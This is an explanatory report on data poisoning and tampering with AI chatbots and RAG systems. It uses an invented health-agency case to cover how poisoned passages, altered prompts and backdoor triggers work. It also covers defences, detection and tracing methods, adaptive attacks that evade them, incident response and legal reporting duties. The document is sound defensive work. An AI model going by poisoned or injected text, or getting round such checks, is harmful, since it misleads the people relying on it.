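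Several experiments in real campaigns have found that political advertising and campaign contact have little or no effect. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on American general elections and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine further experiments of their own also averaged zero. In another experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they found no effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

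Records of AI use in the 2024 elections also fit the sceptics' case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* found that half of the uses it examined were not deceptive, and that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI. But its examples came from a list compiled by the magazine *WIRED*, which contains only known uses of AI to create political content, so a covert change to an organisation's knowledge base would not appear on it.

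In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos in two experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total. In the first experiment, both raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees. About 5 points of this increase remained five weeks later.

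The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to a political chatbot outside an experiment. They bought advertisements on Meta's social networks that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, only 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, an advertisement shown to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and win an estimated 57,000 votes. Even this estimate assumes that the chatbot would persuade people as well as it had persuaded paid volunteers.

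They also estimated that chatbots win votes somewhat more cheaply than video advertising, but they assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect in real life, while chatbots keep all of it. The 12 experts they consulted gave a median estimate of 14% for advertisements, which would make advertising much cheaper than chatbots.

Someone who poisons the health agency's chatbot already has an audience but can't choose what users ask about. In the example, only 2% of users raise the subject the attacker has targeted. After someone edited Grok's instructions in May 2025, it brought up a particular subject even in reply to unrelated questions, which avoided this limit but made the tampering obvious.

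Much of the sceptics' evidence concerns messages that people did not request, on subjects where they already had opinions. It applies less well to the woman who asked about the flu jab, because she chose to ask a source she trusts. Simon and Altay accept that large numbers of people change their beliefs quickly when they trust the source. For example, almost everyone believed news organisations when they reported that Queen Elizabeth II had died. Simon and Altay also accept that AI-generated content could have a stronger effect in a data void.

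An intruder's chance of success therefore depends heavily on the goal. Simon and Altay cite studies in which fact-checks corrected people's false beliefs but barely changed how they felt about a candidate or intended to vote. Likewise, people who believe a planted falsehood may well still vote as before. An intruder who wanted to swing a national election through one organisation's chatbot would probably fail, unless the result was extremely close. Persuading some of the agency's patients to miss a vaccination looks much easier, because they have fewer reasons to resist and need to make only one decision.

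### Loss of trust after a breach

News of a break-in can do harm even if nobody believed a false answer. If the health agency announced that an intruder had altered its guidance, and 5% of its 100,000 users stopped consulting it, it would lose 5,000 users, more than four times as many as saw the false warning. The 5% is another assumption, and no published study appears to have measured public trust before and after an organisation disclosed that someone had poisoned its AI.

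The nearest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment in which people read about different problems with governments' use of AI. Those who read about its lack of transparency agreed more strongly, by one point on the answer scale, that it is difficult to scrutinise how their government reaches decisions. Those who read that AI's decisions are hard to contest felt less able to challenge a decision by the state. The experiment also found declines in trust. Participants read descriptions of AI in government, not news of a break-in, so the results can't be used to replace the 5% figure.

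Hershkovitz argues that suspicion of poisoning is enough to make leaders delay decisions, overrule their AI systems or stop using them. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that some propagandists would welcome exposure, because discovered manipulation can cause as much confusion as successful deception. If so, an intruder could benefit even from a clumsy alteration that staff found within an hour. Neither work measures how often these effects occur.

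It is reasonable for people who relied on a compromised chatbot to be more careful with it, but harmful if they also stop believing the agency's accurate advice. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at recognising false news but tend to be too sceptical of true news. A breach could add to that scepticism, and so could exaggerated reports of a breach, even if the intruder changed nothing.

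## Preventing and detecting tampering

Protecting an AI system from data poisoning is mostly ordinary computer security, applied to every data store that affects its answers. The US National Security Agency gives detailed advice in *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The guide is mainly for organisations that use AI in their work, but it concentrates on training data, so they will have to adapt some of the advice to the documents their AI looks up.

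OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The third version came out on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Prompt injection came first for the third time, although recorded incidents are relatively few. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other nine, which include data and model poisoning, supply chain risks, and weaknesses in the vectors that a search relies on. The ranking reflects practitioners' opinions, so it works better as a checklist than as a guide to how often each attack happens. An altered guidance page could fall under several headings, so an assessor who read only the poisoning entry might miss useful advice.

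### Who can write to each store

The first step is to remove write access from every person and program that can work without it. The health agency's chatbot needs to read the guidance but not change it, so its account should be read-only. An intruder who took over the chatbot could then read the guidance pages, which are already public, but not rewrite them. Web editors could be allowed to change only the pages on their own subjects.

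The NSA advises organisations to classify their data by sensitivity and protect each class to match. Many organisations judge sensitivity by the harm a leak would do, which is the wrong measure for poisoning. Leaking a health agency's page on flu vaccination would do little harm, but a false sentence on it could endanger patients. The health agency should therefore also grade each data store by the damage a false entry could do.

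The next step is to separate prompts from user data. According to CodeWall, one weakness in Lilli's web application gave write access to a database that held both chat messages and system prompts. If the application had only been able to read the prompts, the same weakness might have let an intruder copy them but not change them. The health agency could keep its system prompt with its developers' code, where every change leaves a record, and give the chatbot a copy. It should also divide the agent memory by user, so that one person's conversation can't add a note that the assistant uses when answering someone else.

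Storing the prompt separately limits who can change it, but the model can still treat a sentence on an ordinary guidance page as an instruction. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls this indirect prompt injection.

These limits also fail against an intruder who logs in as someone with permission to edit, because the account is valid and allowed to make the change. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from the editor's phone, makes a stolen password less useful, but it doesn't stop a dishonest editor.

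### What a signature proves

A hash is a short code that software calculates from the contents of a file. Changing even one character changes the hash, so staff can detect tampering by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the original. But an intruder who can also replace the stored hash can get past this check.

A digital signature protects against an intruder who replaces both a file and its hash. The signer's computer combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Without the secret key, the intruder can't produce a valid signature for the altered file. The NSA recommends signing the original version of a dataset and having whoever later changes it sign the revision. It also advises checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit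 the whole database.

A valid signature proves that a file has not changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that its contents are true. If a medical editor mistypes a dose and signs the page, the signature will still be valid. The NSA makes the same point about content credentials, which are signed records attached to a photo or document to describe its origin and edits. They help a reader judge whether something is authentic, but can't by themselves establish that it is true.

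An intruder with a valid account can defeat the check. Many publishing systems could sign a page automatically whenever a logged-in editor saves it. Such a system would also sign an intruder's false sentence, which would then pass every later check. The agency could make this harder by keeping each editor's key on a physical device that the editor has to touch before signing, but a deceived or bribed editor would still sign.

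A RAG system also needs signatures on individual passages. The health agency's indexing program cuts each page into passages, and the signature on a whole page can't be used to verify a passage stored separately. The program should check the page's signature before cutting up the page and then sign each passage, and the chatbot's software should check those signatures before it gives the passages to the model. An intruder who stole the indexing program's key could sign false passages, so the agency has to guard that key as carefully as an editor's.

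Old versions are as useful as signatures, because staff can compare a suspect page with last month's version. The NSA advises storing each lasting change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. It prefers a database that only allows additions, but accepts that an organisation may need to delete material that is no longer relevant.

### Provenance records and review

A provenance record adds the history that a signature lacks. For each passage, it might show which page the text came from, who wrote it, which accounts edited it, and when the indexing program processed it. The NSA recommends keeping this history in a signed, append-only ledger so that no single person can change the data without leaving a trace. If an organisation learned that someone had stolen an editor's password in March, it could use the record to list every page that the editor's account had changed since.

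The record shows which account made a change, but not who was using it. It also doesn't show whether the source was correct, so a complete and accurate history might lead back to a supplier's leaflet that was wrong from the start.

Review is the first of these safeguards in which a person considers whether a change is correct. Someone other than the editor compares the old and new wording, checks any new claim against its source, and approves the change before it goes live. The software has to enforce this, or people can bypass it. In May 2025, the person who altered Grok's prompt got round xAI's review, and the company then added checks to prevent that. When review is enforced, an intruder needs two compromised accounts instead of one.

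Few organisations can review every edit this carefully. The health agency might require approval for any change to a dose, a date or a safety warning, and for every change to the system prompt, since those changes are rare and affect all users. Its editors could correct spelling without approval. Some falsehoods would still get through, because a tired reviewer may approve a plausible sentence without opening the source.

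Software can help check large training files, but it is better at finding odd text than false text. The NSA recommends anomaly detection, which looks for examples that differ statistically from the rest, before each round of training. Experiments with knowledge bases suggest that this may catch little. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that flags text with unusually high perplexity, a measure of unpredictability. Fluent false text can pass such a filter because its wording is not unusual. On a collection of 2.7 million texts, the filter missed nearly all the planted texts in each of nine kinds of attack. On another collection, it caught nearly all the planted texts from three of the nine.

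The NSA also suggests adding clean training data so that good examples outnumber the poisoned ones and the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments showed later in 2025 that this does little against a backdoor. The advice remains reasonable for a falsehood with no trigger if the new data is about the same subject.

### Checks on suppliers

An organisation that rents a model can't review its training data, so it has to rely on the supplier's assurances. The NSA says buyers should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. The word "known" greatly weakens the certificate, because a supplier that never looked for tampering could sign it in good faith. The buyer should also ask how the supplier filters its data and what tests show that the filtering works. The NSA also suggests asking for this evidence,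 though it admits that web-scale filtering is a "best-effort endeavor" with no settled method.

Many large public datasets are lists of links, and the content at a link can change after a curator has approved it. The NSA therefore tells curators to publish a hash of each item, and users to discard any item that no longer matches its hash. This works only if there was a trusted original to compare with. Text scraped from across the web has none, so the NSA recommends believing a claim in it only if many websites agree. That would help little with obscure subjects that only one or two sites cover.

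The NSA also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data if they lack the resources to check it. An agency that rents a chatbot can hardly follow this advice, since developers train most language models on such data. The agency can at least record the exact version of the model it uses, ask to be told about any break-in at the supplier or its contractors, and repeat its tests whenever the model changes. A certificate from the year before would not have helped against the break-in at Mercor, for example.

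### Answering from each passage separately

A chatbot can answer in a way that limits the influence of any false passages that still reach the knowledge base. An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so one persuasive false passage can outweigh several true ones, as often happened in the tests by Zou and colleagues.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, a design in which the model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately and the software then combines the answers. A false passage can corrupt only the answer that comes from it.

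Suppose the health agency's chatbot retrieves ten passages about flu vaccination in pregnancy. Seven of them lead the model to the right answer, one leads it to a wrong answer, and from the other two it replies that it doesn't know. An intruder who replaces one of the seven removes a vote for the right answer and, at worst, adds a vote for the wrong one. After *r* replacements, the right answer's lead is

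(7 − r) − (1 + r) = 6 − 2r

Replacing two passages leaves the right answer ahead by at least 5 to 3, whatever the false passages contain, but replacing three can produce a 4 to 4 tie, so the right answer is no longer guaranteed to win.

Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions. In free text, "yes, it's safe" and "you can have it at any stage" would count as different answers, so Xiang and colleagues devised two other ways to combine answers. One collects the keywords from each answer, counts each word once per answer, and discards those that appear in too few answers. The model then writes its reply from the remaining keywords, without the passages. The other method builds the reply one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when given each passage alone. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one false passage can add at most 1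 to any token's total.

They tested both methods on two small models, using ten passages per question from Google Search, one of them malicious. They could prove that the reply would be right whatever the malicious passage contained for 26% to 38% of short-answer questions and 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, even if the attacker knew how the defence worked. On the short-answer questions, two actual attacks succeeded 37% to 97% of the time against ordinary RAG and 3% to 15% of the time against RobustRAG. The proven figures look worse because they cover every possible attack, not only these two. The proof requires the correct answer and clean copies of the passages, so an organisation can use it to rate a system in advance but not to certify the reply to a user's new question.

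RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG, rather than ten times as long, because each of its ten readings was short. Accuracy without an attack usually changed little on short questions, although in one case it fell from 69% to 62%. The loss was greater for longer texts. The rating for one model's short biographies fell from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the method. Putting two or three passages in each group can recover some accuracy, but a false passage then corrupts a larger share of the votes. Xiang and colleagues left for later work any question whose answer requires combining facts from different passages.

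The method fails when there are few sources. Only two of the agency's documents give the opening date of the small town's vaccination clinic. If an intruder changes one, the vote is 1 to 1. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't reliably pick the right answer from the passages alone unless useful passages outnumbered malicious ones. Their guarantee fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious.

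They also assumed that an attacker could corrupt only a few passages, which is reasonable for web search but less so when an intruder can edit the whole knowledge base. Even one edit could give the attacker several votes if the software had split the altered page into several passages, so the agency should give each source page only one vote. Two pages that copy the same false source would still get two votes.

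### Testing with known questions

Staff can check for tampering by asking the chatbot questions whose answers they already know. They should repeat the tests after each change to the documents, prompt or model, and investigate any answer that has become wrong. They should keep the list of correct answers where the chatbot's editors can't change it, because an intruder with an editor's access could otherwise alter both the chatbot and the list.

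Suppose a false claim appears in 2% of the chatbot's replies about flu vaccination in pregnancy. Each relevant test has a 98% chance of missing it, so the chance that 200 independent tests find it at least once is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98, or 98%

Fewer tests or a rarer falsehood greatly reduce the chance.

| Tests on the affected subject | Chance of finding a claim in 2% of replies | Chance of finding a claim in 0.2% of replies |
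|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 8% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% |

Only questions about the affected subject can reveal the false claim. If the agency spread 200 questions evenly over 50 subjects, it would ask four about flu vaccination in pregnancy and would probably miss the claim. The agency should therefore choose the subjects on which a falsehood would do the most harm and ask many questions about each.

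The tests also have to be independent. If a false claim appears at random in 2% of replies to every question, repeating one question 200 times would work. But if it appears every time for only 2% of the ways people phrase the question, because only those phrasings retrieve the altered page, repeating one phrasing is no better than asking once. Varied questions, ideally ones people have really asked, work in both cases.

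The NSA suggests that a slow decline in a model's overall accuracy probably means the world has changed since its training, while an abrupt and dramatic change points to an attacker. Watching for such changes may help detect sabotage but, like a standard benchmark, would probably miss a false claim on a single subject.

Known-question tests don't reveal backdoors, however many are run, because ordinary questions don't contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger is impractical, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million two-word phrases and a trigger can be longer. The poisoned examples are also hard to find in the training data. Anand (2026) notes in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that a few hundred files can easily go unnoticed because the data is so large and varied.

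Checking every live answer may catch a backdoor that advance testing misses, because it also covers the conversations in which someone uses the trigger. The knowledge-graph check by Alber and colleagues works this way, but it recognises only certain medical claims. For most organisations, the best protection against backdoors is to control who can write to the fine-tuning data.

### Tracing a false answer to its source

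Once a test or a complaint has revealed a false answer, staff need to find the text that caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) suggests giving users a button to report wrong answers. A tracing method called RAGForensics then takes the question and the answer and has a language model judge which of the retrieved texts are poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's judgement. It ranks the texts in the knowledge base by similarity to the question, then tests them in batches of five to see whether each batch makes the model repeat the false answer. It stops when half the batches have failed to do so, which usually leaves a few dozen candidates. RAGOrigin then scores each candidate on its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from it, and how probable it makes the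 false answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them and divides the candidates into two groups, treating the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, took a different approach in June 2026. Their method, TRACE, looks for signs of poisoning before the chatbot answers, so nobody has to notice a mistake first. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved passage affects the model's readiness to give an answer:

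influence of token i = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x)‖

Here x is the passage, with each token turned into a vector xᵢ, and y is a standard opening such as "Yes, the answer is:". The formula measures how much the probability of that opening changes when a token's vector changes slightly. TRACE picks out the most influential words in each passage and keeps those that recur across several passages. It then repeats the measurement with each of these words in place of the standard opening, and raises an alarm if influential words again recur. The words it finds often include the attacker's chosen answer. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE found that answer for about 90% of questions in two test collections and for over 70% in a third.

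The table gives results from the two papers. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin classify individual texts, while TRACE classifies the whole set of passages retrieved for a question, so its rates are not directly comparable with theirs. The results for attackers who adapt come from tests on one collection, in which Zhang and colleagues modified the attacks to evade RAGOrigin.

| Method | Poisoned material found | False alarms | Against attackers who adapt |
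|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 99–100% of texts that plant a false answer; 13–46% of texts that make the chatbot refuse to answer | Up to 6% of clean texts | 87–100% of texts that plant a false answer; up to 13% false alarms |
| RAGOrigin | Over 99% of texts | Up to 3% of clean texts | Nearly 100% of texts; up to 4% false alarms |
| TRACE, balanced setting | 88% of poisoned questions | 13% of clean questions | No results reported |

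RAGForensics missed most of the texts that blocked answers, because instructions inside them misled the model judging them. It did much better on texts that produced false answers, which are the greater concern for public opinion. After Zhang and colleagues removed the texts that RAGOrigin identified, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. But the people who built this defence also devised the attacks meant to evade it, and outsiders may find better ones. In most of the tests, the attacker also added five new texts for each question. An intruder who instead changes one date on a genuine page barely changes the page's similarity to the question, which removes much of the evidence that RAGOrigin uses.

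RAGOrigin always divides the candidate documents into two groups, so it can flag clean documents as poisoned when the model has made a mistake. Before using it, staff have to establish that the wrong answer came from the documents.

TRACE's false alarms are a serious problem for everyday use. Suppose the health agency's chatbot receives 100,000 questions and one in 1,000 retrieves poisoned passages. At the balanced setting, TRACE would catch about 88 of the 100 poisoned cases but raise more than 13,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A stricter setting lowered the false-alarm rate to about 8%, which would still produce nearly 8,000 false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE for a first screening, with further checks before anyone acts on an alarm.

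TRACE raises more false alarms when honest documents agree with each other. On 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the right answer, it raised false alarms 39% of the time. An agency that repeats the same vaccine advice on many pages could therefore trigger a false alarm. TRACE looks for words that recur across passages, and Chen and colleagues have not shown that it can detect a single altered page. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that rent out models don't normally provide.

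*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) proposes RAGCharacter, software that works with rented models and can narrow the search to a few words. The software saves the exact text that the model received for each answer. When someone reports a false answer, it hides one passage at a time and asks the model again. If the chatbot gave the wrong opening date for a clinic, and the error disappears when the software hides the second passage, that passage is probably responsible. The software then does the same with sentences and phrases inside the passage. It tests at most five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases in each round, which keeps the cost down.

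Finding the exact planted words lets staff correct a sentence without discarding an otherwise sound page. Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter against five kinds of attack on six models, and reported that it had the best balance between finding planted words and wrongly flagging others among the methods they compared. But RAGCharacter starts by looking for a passage that contains the wrong answer, and there may be no false sentence to find if an intruder has slanted the chatbot's replies by making accurate but one-sided documents rank higher, as in the FlippedRAG experiments.

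## Responding when tampering is found

Staff who immediately delete a false sentence from a guidance page can destroy evidence of when it appeared and what else the intruder changed. It is safer to preserve the evidence first, then stop the affected function, find the first bad change, restore clean data, find out who received false answers, send those people corrections, and test the system before reopening it.

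### Three weeks at the health agency

In this invented example, an intruder has stolen a web editor's password. As in the earlier calculation, about 1,200 people a month, or 40 a day, see a false warning about the flu vaccine.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday, October 29 | The intruder changes a small clinic's opening date, perhaps to see whether anyone notices. |
| Monday, November 2 | The intruder adds a false warning to the main page on flu vaccination in pregnancy. The chatbot starts repeating it the next morning. |
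| Monday, November 16, 9:00 | A midwife reports a false answer that a patient showed her. |
| 9:15 | Staff copy the pages, index, system prompt, agent memory and logs to storage that the editor's account can't reach. They also suspend the automatic deletion of old logs. |
| 9:30 | They switch off answers about vaccination, direct users to a phone line and lock the stolen account. |
| 14:00 | The edit history leads them back to the change on October 29. |
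| Tuesday, November 17 | They restore the guidance from a backup made on October 28, reapply the genuine edits made since, and rebuild the index. |
| Wednesday, November 18 | The answer log shows that 520 people received the false warning. The agency writes to the 130 whose contact details it has and publishes a correction for the rest. |
| Friday, November 20 | After testing, the chatbot answers questions about vaccination again. |

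Staff copy the stored data first here because copying takes only minutes. If it would take hours, they should first switch off the affected answers, which normally leaves the data unchanged. They can keep the rest of the chatbot running because the edit history suggests that the intruder changed only a few pages. If the intruder might have changed the system prompt or the model, staff would have to close the whole service, since both affect every answer.

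The midwife complained about the warning of November 2, but the stolen account had also changed the clinic's opening date four days earlier. Restoring a backup from November 1 would have brought back the false date. Staff therefore need to check every edit from the stolen account, then compare the other pages with an older copy in case the intruder used a second account. This can take a long time. About three months after its break-in, Mercor announced that it had completed its investigation.

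Before reopening, staff should repeat their known-question tests on the affected subjects and add the questions from the complaints. They should also check the passages the search returns, because the chatbot might happen to answer correctly while a false passage is still in the index.

### Repairing documents and models

Editors can delete a false document and rebuild the index within a day, but a second false document that had ranked just below it could then take its place. RAGForensics, the tracing method in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore works in rounds and stops only when the top search results contain no poisoned texts.

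Copies of the false answer can also survive outside the knowledge base. Some chatbots keep a cache of ready-made answers to common questions, which may still supply the old answer after the page is corrected. The assistant may also have saved a note that a user has decided against the vaccine. A search for tampering would probably miss that note because it accurately records what the user said. Users may have printed the answer or forwarded it to friends, and the agency can't recall those copies. The conversation log also contains the 520 false replies, which staff must leave out if they ever fine-tune a model on old chats.

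If the falsehood is in a model's weights, the developer can return to a checkpoint from before the poisoned training or retrain on clean data. An organisation that has fine-tuned a rented model also has the quicker option of going back to the supplier's original model and relying on its own guidance pages until it has trained a clean replacement.

Retraining works only if staff have found all the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any examples left in the training data can put the backdoor into the new model too. Restoring a checkpoint could also fail if the poisoning began earlier than staff thought.

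### Can a model unlearn the poison?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. They applied the methods to an image classifier and to a version of GPT-2, an old language model, that had 355 million weights and judged whether film reviews were positive. None consistently matched retraining from scratch.

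The success of further training on clean images depended on the kind of poisoning. In one test, poisoned images had cut a classifier's accuracy to about 70%. Further training raised it to 87%, compared with 89% for a model retrained without the poisoned images. The same approach usually failed against poisoning aimed at particular inputs, but the model's general accuracy stayed high, so that measure alone would not have revealed the failure.

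Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoning is hard to undo, and tested both on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so reversing their effect takes more training. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the change. This fits the earlier finding that later training mostly removes what it directly contradicts.

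Later work has not solved the problem. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on poisoned image classifiers and found that its success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. The review *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most unlearning research on language models has used small models with 7 or 8 billion weights. It also raises the question of whether further training might undo unlearning, and warns that an attacker could submit false removal requests to damage a model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as still in its early stages.

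Some researchers have worked on the more realistic case in which defenders have found only part of the poison. Schoepf and Foster's method reduced the average loss of accuracy from unlearning to 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. *Delta-Influence* (2024) tries to trace the harmful training examples before unlearning them. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (June 2026) still reported that existing methods often fail to remove poisoned behaviour, but its evidence is the study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm that finding. For now, an organisation is safer keeping several old checkpoints and a trusted copy of its training data than relying on unlearning.

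### What a correction can do

Repairing the chatbot does nothing for people who have already read the false answer. Psychologists use the term "continued influence" for the effect that misinformation keeps after someone has corrected it. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a small remaining effect, a correlation of r = −0.05. For two groups of equal size, this converts to a difference in standard deviations of

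d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) ≈ −0.10

If people's ratings of the vaccine's safety typically vary by 25 points, as in the earlier example, the remaining effect would be about 2.5 points on the 100-point scale. The average effect was only just statistically significant, and it varied widely between situations. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the misinformation, here the agency itself. They worked less well when the misinformation had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late, all of which could apply to a poisoned official chatbot.

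The evidence on scientific subjects is more disputed. Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies and found that attempts to correct misinformation about science were on average unsuccessful. The estimated benefit was d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). In the vaccine example, that would be an improvement of about 3 points, with a range from 1 point worse to 6.5 points better. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues rejected this conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), but Chan and Albarracín defended it in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025).

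Some of the disagreement may come from combining different measures. Chan and Albarracín's analysis includes studies of how people update their beliefs and studies of continued influence. A correction can succeed on the first measure by greatly reducing belief in a false claim, yet fail on the second because people remain more misled than if they had never heard the claim.

The agency's correction will come later than the rebuttals in Costello and colleagues' experiment, but it can be just as specific. The agency could write, "Between November 3 and 16, our chatbot wrongly warned against the flu vaccine in pregnancy. We recommend the vaccine at every stage of pregnancy. If you cancelled an appointment because of this answer, you can rebook here." It should also briefly explain why the warning was wrong. The offer to rebook may matter more than the change in belief, because a woman who trusts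 the vaccine again is still unprotected until she gets it.

### The privacy cost of answer logs

The agency can send that message to the right people only if its log links answers to users. Otherwise, it would have to write to every user, which would introduce the false warning to thousands of people who never saw it. The log should also record the time of each answer, the passages behind it, and the versions of the model and system prompt. Searching the log for answers that used the altered passage is more reliable than searching the answers for its wording, because the model may have rephrased it.

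A log like this creates a privacy risk, because even a question about the flu jab may reveal that someone is pregnant. The exposed databases at Sears Home Services show how easily millions of conversations can become public. The agency could reduce this risk by storing contact details separately, linking them to the answers by a random code, and letting only a few people connect the two. The log would still not be anonymous, since people often type identifying details into their questions.

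The agency also has to decide how long to keep the log. In the earlier example, six months of tampering exposed 7,200 people. If the agency deleted its records after 30 days, it could identify at most about 1,200 of them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose, but it doesn't set a specific period for chatbot logs. An agency that keeps logs to correct false answers should therefore base the period on how long tampering might go unnoticed, and record its reasons.

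### When the law requires a report

The European Data Protection Board's page *Personal data breaches* includes the accidental or unlawful alteration of personal data in its definition of a breach under the GDPR, so a breach need not involve theft. The board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) call this an "integrity breach". An intruder who adds a false vaccine reaction to a woman's note in the agent memory causes an integrity breach, but one who changes a clinic's opening date does not, because the date is not information about a person.

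The organisation must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high. In the example, the agency would have until about Thursday morning, a day before the chatbot reopens. By then it would need to find out whether the attacker had also used the stolen account to open the chat logs, because reading personal data without authorisation is also a breach.

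These rules may soon loosen. The European Commission has proposed a 96-hour deadline and would require organisations to notify authorities only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk (LexBlog, 2025). Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The member states will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the present rules still apply.

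Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed this and other requirements until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who receives public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Some systems that public authorities already use have until August 2, 2030.

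Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health, usually within 15 days. The postponement does not mention this article, but it delays the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty will have little practical effect until those rules apply. Even then, a chatbot that gives general vaccine information would probably not be high-risk, although one designed to give individual medical advice might count as a medical device. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. If the same company develops both the model and the AI system built on it, the EU's AI Office supervises that system and receives the incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

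California's SB 53, summarised in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both apply to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so an agency that rents such a model and fine-tunes it a little does not qualify. The full texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define a reportable incident in nearly the same words. Under both, unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Neither definition mentions training data, so it is unclear whether either covers weights that a developer's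 own staff adjusted in ordinary training on poisoned text.

Both laws also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", but only if the model helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without human oversight or escaped control. A false vaccine warning would not qualify, even if it harmed many people.

| Law | Who must report | Does a false fact in the agency's guidance count? | Deadline |
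|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data, if they are in the EU or serve people there | Only if the intruder also altered, read or destroyed personal data | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, once those rules apply; developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Probably not | Usually 15 days for high-risk systems |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
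| RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

An ordinary organisation therefore generally has no duty under these four laws to report tampering that changed only non-personal facts in its chatbot's documents. Other rules may still apply. The EU's NIS2 directive, for instance, requires many organisations in health, energy and other important sectors to report significant security incidents, and a contract may require a supplier to tell its customers. But a company not covered by such rules could find an altered page, restore it and tell nobody, which is one more reason the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare.
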